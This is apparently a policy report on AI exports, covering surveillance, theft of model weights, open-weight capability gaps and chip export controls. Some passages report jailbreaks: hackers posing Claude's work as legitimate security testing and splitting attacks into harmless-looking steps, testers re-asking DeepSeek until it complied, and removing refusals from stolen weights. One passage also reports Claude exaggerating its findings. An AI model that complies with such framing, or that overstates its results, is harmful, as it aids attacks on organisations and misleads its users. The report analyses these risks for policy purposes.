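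The trade data also suggest that governments buy AI along with other tools of coercion. Autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese weapons in years of unrest as well, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not change. A government that is expanding its coercive power in general might make do with more police or guns if it could not get AI.

However, institutions alone don't easily explain the findings from within China. The prefectures and counties studied all belonged to the same one-party state, yet those with more surveillance technology appear to have had less protest and, for some years, more political prisoners. Most plausibly, the tools do increase repression, but mainly where courts, elections and the press don't restrain the people who use them. An exporter therefore learns more from knowing who will use a system, and who can stop them, than from its technical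 description alone.

### From face recognition to chips and language models

These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of current exports' effect on repression than to its size. Xu's theory depends on the government identifying its determined opponents, and language models should help with that at least as much as cameras do, because they can judge people's opinions from what they write. But the data on purchases and exports end between 2019 and 2021, before governments had capable language models, so researchers can't use them to estimate how many more arrests a chatbot would cause.

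Face-recognition contracts with police have a clear purpose, but AI chips have many uses, and surveillance may need only a small share of the chips. At the file length and price assumed earlier for checking false alarms, a language model could read a file on each of a million people for $15,000. A government could afford that every month, with or without a large data centre. A study that compared countries by the number of chips they import might therefore find no link with repression, even if AI was making repression much easier. That result would be weak evidence that chip exports are safe, and somewhat better evidence that limiting the number of chips is the wrong way to prevent surveillance.

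The Gulf states also differ from the places these researchers studied. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that do not depend on natural resources, because their rulers have tight budgets and must choose between paying for welfare and police. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can more easily afford both. Both governments allow so little public protest that a count of protests would hardly change, whatever technology the police bought. The election measure would not help either, since it already gives its lowest score to countries without elections, and Saudi Arabia holds none at the national level.

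The easing of American rules for the UAE in July 2026 is a weak natural experiment because it affected only one country, in the same year as a war with Iran that could have led to more arrests by itself. Researchers would learn more by comparing records of which agencies used the chips and models, and when they got access, with dated records of arrests, travel bans and prosecutions for online posts. Cloud providers and AI developers hold some of the usage and access records and could share them with outside researchers without naming individual users.

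## What an adversary gains from leaked AI

A rival state that steals an American model's weights gains only the difference between that model and the best one it could otherwise get by downloading an open-weight model, training its own, or buying access to the original through a reseller. For China, the recipient that worries Washington most, that difference is currently some months of progress.

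### What it takes to run a stolen model

A thief first needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. Developers of closed frontier models don't publish their models' sizes, but the Chinese company Moonshot published the size of its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. At one byte per weight, a model of that size fills 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the thief would need at least 20 of them, or in practice 24, in three servers of eight. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s, which could hold only a tenth of such a model. At the price it paid, 24 would cost about $1.5 million.

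Three servers are enough for a team of hackers or analysts, but not for an army or a national industry. Even 10,000 H200 chips could hold only about 400 copies of the model.

The thief also needs engineers who can write software to run the model and connect it to other programs, which is hard to do well. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies hosting open-weight models sometimes introduce bugs that slightly degrade them, even though the developers want those models to run well. A thief gets no help from the developer, but could buy access to the genuine model and compare its answers with the copy's. Large Chinese AI companies have people who can do this work, but a criminal gang or a small intelligence service might not.

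Finally, the thief has to get the model running before free models catch up with it.

### Use without safeguards or monitoring

Someone who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals, because the weights still contain the knowledge needed to answer dangerous requests. A thief also avoids the developer's screening programs, monitoring staff and power to close accounts, because these are not part of the weights.

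An adversary can get past some open-weight models' refusals without retraining them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that when DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

A spy agency may value the secrecy of running a stolen model as much as the model's lack of refusals. Anthropic discovered the Malian, Iranian and Chinese surveillance projects described earlier because the users were on its service. If they had run a stolen copy on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no records to examine.

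### How many months behind

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the newest open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

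The gap is wider on tests whose questions developers can't see. The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. The private figure could also be somewhat too high, because testers often keep their questions secret by using outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

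The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model was about two months behind. On the centre's own, some of them unpublished, it was about eight months behind, according to CAISI (2026). The centre fitted all the results to a formula from educational testing:

chance that model i solves task j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability of i − difficulty of j))

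The centre used records of which models had solved which tasks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It then looked for the first American model to reach DeepSeek's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released at almost the same time, scored 1,260. Each extra 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds on any given task. It would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. A gap of eight months can therefore make a large practical difference.

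AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, gives a similar figure for a newer model.

| Measured by | Model or group tested | Type of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
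| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, partly unpublished | 8 |
| *how far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

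How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends on the test. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat them at front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of its hacking ability, put it well below the best American models.

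About six months is a reasonable working figure for how far Chinese AI models trail American ones in late 2026, though the gap ranges from three to ten months depending on the task. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months.

All these figures measure the gap from the day a developer releases a model to the public. A thief who took an unreleased model from a developer's servers could gain more. Data centres abroad mostly run models that are already on sale, so the figures are a fair guide to what a thief could gain there.

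### The useful life of a stolen model

If the gap is g months, a stolen model is better than the free alternatives for about g months after its release. The thief loses part of that time if the model is already some months old when they steal it, and more while they get it running:

months of advantage = g − age of the model when stolen − months needed to set it up

With one month for setting up, the formula gives:

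| Gap | Stolen on release | Stolen four months after release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 6 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| 9 months | 8 months | 4 months |

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was free to download and matched o1-preview on several tests. Someone who had stolen o1-preview on its first day and spent a month setting it up would have had about three months' use of it before R1 came out.

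Relying on the formula is risky because it uses the time open models took to catch up with past frontier models to predict how long they will take to catch up with today's. AISI warns that its results don't show whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

An undetected intruder is much worse than a single leak, because a thief who keeps access to the developer's servers can steal each new model as it appears and maintain the advantage indefinitely.

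A stolen model could have a lasting effect if it helped the thief do AI research, because the thief would keep the resulting progress after the model itself was out of date. Suppose a Chinese laboratory's research goes 20 per cent faster with the stolen model than with the best free one, and this advantage lasts five months. The laboratory would gain one extra month of progress, or five if the stolen model doubled the pace.

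AI already does some of this work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly all the code for the LessWrong analysis and researched the benchmarks, though people directed it and sometimes overruled it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising fast, which suggests the company finds it valuable. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so a laboratory short of chips would gain less from a model that can write more experiments than the laboratory can run.

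### What China's military has done with American models

The first substantial public evidence that Chinese military researchers were using an American language model came in 2024. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a paper by six researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' main research body. The six researchers had adapted a small version of Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker had used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare strategies, and another paper described using Llama for policing.

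Llama is an open-weight model, so the researchers did not have to steal it. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it could do little to enforce those terms against someone who had downloaded the weights.

The paper did not establish that ChatBIT was useful. It reported that ChatBIT did better than some models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how this was measured or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much with only 100,000 military dialogue records, when other models train on trillions of tokens. Meta had an interest in playing down the story, and the comparison is a little unfair, because adapting a finished model takes far less data than training one from scratch. Still, ChatBIT started from a small model well behind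 the frontier.

According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the report to argue for the ENFORCE Act, which could have stopped American developers from publishing model weights.

China's military has since turned to Chinese models. Just Security cites the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, which found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. A CSET study of nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts, also cited by Just Security, found that China's policy of joining civilian and military research gives the armed forces regular access to commercial laboratories' work. American officials say that DeepSeek has willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The contracts are good evidence of what the military wants to buy,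 but they don't show how well the systems work.

A leak to a Chinese company could therefore reach the armed forces fairly easily. But the same contracts show that the military can already get a capable model from a domestic supplier. A stolen American model would help it mainly with tasks the domestic models can't yet do.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and had divided the attack into steps that looked harmless. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people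 made only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

Some security specialists doubted this account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other companies would need to check its claims. Some critics asked why spies had got so much more out of Claude than honest researchers could, and pointed out that the hackers relied largely on common, publicly available tools. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work. The company later corrected an overstatement of the attack's speed.

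The broad claim has since become easier to believe, because government testers have watched newer models carry out long simulated attacks without human help. Those tests can't confirm the figure of 80 to 90 per cent or the link to the Chinese state, which both still depend on Anthropic's private records.

The hackers used Claude through accounts on Anthropic's service, so Anthropic was able to spot them, close their accounts and warn the organisations they had attacked. It could have done none of this if they had been running a stolen copy of Claude's weights.

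### How better hacking raises the stakes

A six-month lead matters more when models improve faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks models can complete reliably, measured in hours of an expert's time. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the new trend predicted. A model that is six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long if the doubling time is eight months, and about 2.4 times as long if it is 4.7 months.

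The joint test of Kimi K3 gives a more concrete idea of what a thief would gain. The testers had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable finished six and seven times out of ten. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

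These tests were easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the simulated network and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also had only limited access to Kimi K3. But the difference between 20 successes and none suggests that, for the hardest kinds of hacking, a thief would gain a capability that no free model had at the time.

AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get a model of the same quality without safeguards. The theft of a closed model takes that time away, and if nobody notices the theft, defenders will wrongly believe they still have months to prepare.

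### Why extra compute is different

A stolen model is a finished product that loses its advantage within months. Chips last for years, and their owner can use them to train new models, test research ideas, or run any model for many users. At a third of their peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 35 days using 16-bit numbers, or about half that time using less precise 8-bit numbers. The chips could therefore complete roughly 30 to 60 such runs in three years.

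The gains from a stolen model and from extra chips can be compared, very roughly, in months of progress. If smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute, as Grunewald estimates, they have nearly doubled what Chinese companies would otherwise have. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Doubling a laboratory's compute is therefore equivalent to about eight months of algorithmic progress, slightly more than the six months a stolen model might provide. The laboratory can also use the extra compute for each new model until the chips wear out or become too outdated.

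This comparison assumes that one laboratory could use all of China's chips, but they are spread over many owners. The eight-month estimate is also uncertain. Even so, the comparison suggests that a steady flow of chips probably matters more to China's long-term position than a single theft of weights.

China has a lot to gain from more compute because it has far less than the United States. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. It also cites a senior American official who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The official offered no public proof. If the official is right, leaked chips have already helped DeepSeek, a supplier to the Chinese military, to produce a model.

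Mass use of AI also takes a lot of compute. Chan told a congressional committee in 2026 that China's leaders mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government, rather than build a machine that matches people at everything. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, notes that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

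### What is already public

Sceptics argue that little is left to leak. Researchers publish many of their methods, and companies give away models that are only a few months behind the best. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and that this openness helps them stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

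China also has less use for American open-weight models than it did when its researchers adapted Llama. In December 2026 the best of them, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese military researchers can now get a better model from Moonshot than any American open-weight model. Other adversaries, such as Iran and North Korea, can download Kimi too, so they would also gain only the last few months of progress by stealing a closed American model.

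An older model is cheaper and good enough for much intelligence work, such as translating and sorting intercepted messages. In AISI's simulated attacks, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an agency with many poorly defended targets might prefer to make about 70 with DeepSeek's model.

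Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed 64 Chinese-language journal articles and found that dozens of scholars from the military and the defence industry doubted that China's forces were ready to use AI well. They worried about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Stealing a language model would solve none of these problems, and the model could be obsolete before the military finished testing it.

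This argument is convincing for weapons and battlefield command, which take years to change, but much less so for espionage. A hacking unit can start using a new model within days, and it needs only one success against a valuable target. The argument from open weights also depends on open models staying close behind the leading closed ones. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, or chip controls begin to hold Chinese developers back, free models will fall further behind and a stolen model will be worth more.

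## Whether withholding the technology lowers the risk

Refusing to sell lowers the risk only to the extent that the buyer's alternatives are worse. If a Chinese company can supply something nearly as good, the buyer ends up almost as capable, and the United States loses its say over how the buyer uses the technology.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, Sam Winter-Levy sorted American views on AI exports into three strategies, which he called control, diffusion and leverage.

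Supporters of control would keep advanced chips and models among close allies, such as Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Their best argument is that a lead of even a year or two could matter enormously if AI will soon bring large military and economic advantages, and that a data centre in the Gulf puts part of that lead within reach of a government with different interests. They also fear that each new country able to train frontier models will make it harder for the others to slow down and test theirs.

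Washington has given up this approach in the Gulf, but support for it is strong when the buyer is China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Senate bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and compel allies to match some American restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on rented chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

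Supporters of diffusion would sell the technology widely and quickly. They argue that customers who build their software around one supplier's chips and cloud find it expensive to switch, which gives the first seller a lasting advantage. They also expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, which would make wide adoption more valuable than a short lead.

Nvidia is the most prominent supporter of this view. Jensen Huang, who stepped down as its chief executive in November 2026, had called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, similarly argued that chip sales to the Gulf keep China out of the region. Fast Company South Africa's *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed or is it doomed to fail* (2025), which quotes Sacks, doubts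 that any number of chips could win the Gulf states over.

Those who want to use AI exports as leverage would attach conditions to sales. Some would ask only for security measures, such as customer checks and chip registers. Others would also ask for military access or votes at the United Nations. Both groups want to bargain now because American chips are scarce and Chinese production is growing.

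The Biden administration wrote this idea into the AI Diffusion Rule, as the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains. The Trump administration prefers individual deals. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says access now depends on strategic loyalty and often on the ability to pay. Bargaining has its own drawbacks. While Microsoft and G42 waited for licences, Chinese officials reportedly told the Emiratis that the delay proved the Americans were unreliable.

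All three strategies depend on whether a refused buyer will turn to China. If it will, control achieves little and threatening to withhold chips gives the seller little leverage. If it won't, both work, and selling without conditions gives up concessions the buyer would have made. The answer can also change over time. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough within two years cares only whether China can supply a substitute now, while someone who expects decades of gradual change also has to consider what China could supply later.

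### Chips

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, can't yet replace Nvidia in a large foreign data centre. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were the more advanced 910C. On paper a 910C is about 80 per cent as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs were equivalent to about 520,000 H100s. The preliminary agreement with the UAE allowed for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s if each chip counts as roughly 2.5. If Huawei had sent the UAE every 910C it shipped in 2025, it would have supplied about two-fifths of that amount.

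The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia. Even assuming that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, it estimates that their total computing power would be only 5, 4 and 2 per cent of Nvidia's in those years. The Council, which favours export controls, describes these assumptions as very generous to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' count suggests that the 2025 figure was about right rather than generous, but the conclusion holds either way. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Huawei does not plan to make a chip that matches Nvidia's H200 until late 2027 at the earliest.

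China also has little reason to export chips while its own companies are short of them. Huawei's known attempts to export them have been small. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering older chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

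The UAE did not turn to Huawei when American licences were slow, and G42 removed its Huawei equipment during those years. Because G42 expected better chips in return, its behaviour is evidence that leverage can work, but it does not show what the company would have done if the United States had refused outright.

Gulf buyers have turned to China when the Chinese product was good enough. According to Vandenbroeck, some American technology companies hesitated to work with Gulf governments after Khashoggi's murder in 2018, and Chinese companies sold the region cheap bundles of mobile networks and cloud services. This reversed when American AI chips became available. Huawei's contracts in the Gulf stalled after the 2025 deals, according to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

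Chinese chips are a better substitute for running models than for training them. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after failed attempts on Huawei's chips, but used Huawei's mainly to run its models. Withholding the technology can therefore keep a country from training a frontier model for some years, but it would do much less to stop a police force that needs only a few hundred chips to read people's messages.

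### Models and surveillance products

A government that can't buy access to a closed American model can download a Chinese one that is probably less than a year behind. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated that China's DeepSeek had 43 per cent of the market in Russia, 49 per cent in Cuba and 56 per cent in Belarus, where American AI companies offer little or no service. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in alarming Washington, but its estimates are consistent with customers turning to China when American companies refuse them.

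Some customers choose Chinese models even when they can get American ones. Singapore has full access to American services, and AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on models from Meta and Google. Yet it built a 2025 version on Alibaba's Qwen. Free weights appeal to customers because they can adapt them and run them privately. Selling closed models more widely would therefore win back only some users of Chinese models. To compete for the rest, American companies would have to publish better weights of their own, which nobody could recall after release.

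Withholding the technology probably matters least for finished surveillance products, because Chinese companies already supply more countries than American ones do. Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance cameras, has been on the American Entity List since October 2019. The listing restricts what American companies can sell to Hikvision, but other countries can still buy its cameras, and its sales outside China grew from roughly 16 billion yuan in 2019 to 26 billion in 2024.

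Withholding surveillance technology might have worked when American companies began supplying Chinese police systems, because China's own industry could offer very little then. Refusing now would mostly move the contract to another seller, except for components such as advanced chips. A company may still have a good moral reason to refuse to take part in repression that it can't prevent.

### What happened when Washington licensed the H200

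In January 2026 BIS offered China something it had previously withheld, which allows a partial test of the argument from the other direction. Its rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score under 21,000 performance points and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory. The H200 scores about 15,800, while Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and remained off limits. An applicant has to meet several conditions, set out by BIS:

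- **American customers first.** The sales can't delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for one.
- **A cap on volume.** Total exports of a chip to China can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Checks on users.** The buyer must keep out military users and screen its cloud customers. The applicant must list those from China and seven other countries.
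- **Limits on models.** A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to pass on weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check a sample from each shipment in the United States.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them to the United States, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff, before sending them to China. The laboratory can confirm how fast a chip is, but not who will use it afterwards. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that the United States can't feasibly control the users. The promise about weights is especially hard to enforce. Read literally, it would seem to stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model it had trained on the chips, even though Alibaba normally publishes its models.

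IAPS put the cap at about 890,000 chips and said that exports on that scale would raise China's processing power by over 250 per cent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline is presumably what China would otherwise add in a year. Epoch's figures imply that China already had roughly two million H100-equivalents, and 890,000 H200s would still add about 45 per cent to that total.

Washington approved nearly that many. In November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the licence records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Alibaba and Tencent received approvals, although the American defence department lists both as Chinese military companies. That list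 differs from the export rules' definition of a military user, so the approvals did not necessarily break the rule, but they suggest that BIS applied the condition narrowly.

Few of the chips reached mainland China. Grunewald's estimate of about 40,000 fits *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report in which one source said several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Two sources said around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.

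The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) gives a price of about $27,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia sold about 89,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in earlier quarters, or distributors may hold chips that it hasn't yet counted as sold. The anonymous sources may also have been wrong.

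Mainland engineers can use chips in Hong Kong over a network, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The city lies outside the mainland's customs border, although American export rules treat it as part of China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland. A count of chips that entered the mainland may therefore understate what Chinese developers gained, though chips provide no computing power until they are installed.

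Chinese companies wanted the chips. They had ordered more than two million by January, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. Their government was the obstacle, as it reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s for training and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running models. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, thinks the aim is to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers, even though Nvidia's hardware is better.

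Beijing itself limited China's dependence on American chips, which weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent. But the earlier controls may still have influenced Chinese policy. By 2026 Beijing had seen Washington cut off one Nvidia chip after another, and it might otherwise have been more willing to rely on American suppliers. The episode is also weak evidence about the UAE or Malaysia, which have no domestic equivalent of Huawei to protect.

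### The satellite precedent

People who expect refusals to backfire often cite American controls on communications satellites. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Loral's engineers helped investigate the crash, and a congressional committee later concluded that advice of this kind could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods from March 1999, so manufacturers needed State Department approval even for sales to allies.

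European competitors took advantage of the strict American controls on satellite exports. Alcatel developed satellites that it advertised as free of American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. By one widely quoted estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 per cent in 1999 to about 50 per cent less than a decade later. In a Commerce Department survey, American space companies blamed the controls for about $588 million a year in lost sales between 2003 and 2006. The government moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export controls in 2014, but kept the ban on sales to China.

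How much of the decline the controls caused is disputed, and the Carnegie Endowment study says only that they "may have" helped foreign rivals. Satellite orders also fell after 2000 because many telecoms companies collapsed, while European manufacturers merged and improved. Only about 20 large commercial satellites were ordered worldwide each year, so one contract could move a country's share by five percentage points. The companies that reported lost sales also wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to overstate their losses.

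The substitute satellites also contained some American parts, though they were supposedly free of them. Aeroflex, an American supplier, agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million for unlicensed exports, including parts that had ended up in these satellites. Alcatel's successor then dropped the product. The controls did much of what Congress intended, because China's rockets lost most of their Western customers.

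The precedent is a reasonable warning about controls on exports to allies and on products that others already make well. It applies better to AI models, for which China offers a strong alternative, than to the best AI chips, which have no strong alternative yet. It would apply more to chips if Huawei or a company in an allied country caught up with Nvidia.

### What an exporter can take back

Exporters can also choose the form of a sale, and some forms are much easier to undo than others.

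| Form of transfer | What the exporter can undo | Risks it largely removes | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to a model run in the United States | It can close the account the same day, but can't recall answers | Smuggled chips, seizure, theft by the host state's staff | Distillation; surveillance work that the provider fails to notice |
| Chips abroad run by an American operator | It can stop the service and delete its copy of the weights, but the chips stay | Resale by a local owner; hidden tenants, if the operator checks its customers | Physical theft of weights, secret orders from the host state, seizure |
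| Chips owned by a foreign firm | It can refuse repairs, updates and later deliveries | Theft of closed weights, if no American developer runs its models there | Diversion, hidden tenants, surveillance, military use |
| Released weights | Nothing | Theft, because the weights are already public | Any use by anyone with enough chips |

BIS partly follows this order in its November rule, which is less strict with American operators in Malaysia and four other countries than with local ones. An American operator has more to lose from breaking American law, and prosecutors can reach its executives. But its presence does little to protect the weights from the host state. For the most capable models, it is considerably safer to host them in the United States and provide access from there.

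In a dispute, a foreign government can lose any technology that an American company can switch off, so a government that wants independence may prefer worse chips or an open-weight model that it controls. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the Gulf, calling American leverage there fragile without resilience and enforceable compliance. A supplier can ease buyers' fear of being cut off by promising continued service as long as they meet published conditions, but each promise limits the supplier's freedom to withdraw.

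The exporting government also has to be willing to use its legal powers. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. According to ABC News, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The US government could legally have stopped those deliveries sooner, and each month of delay could put more chips beyond its control.
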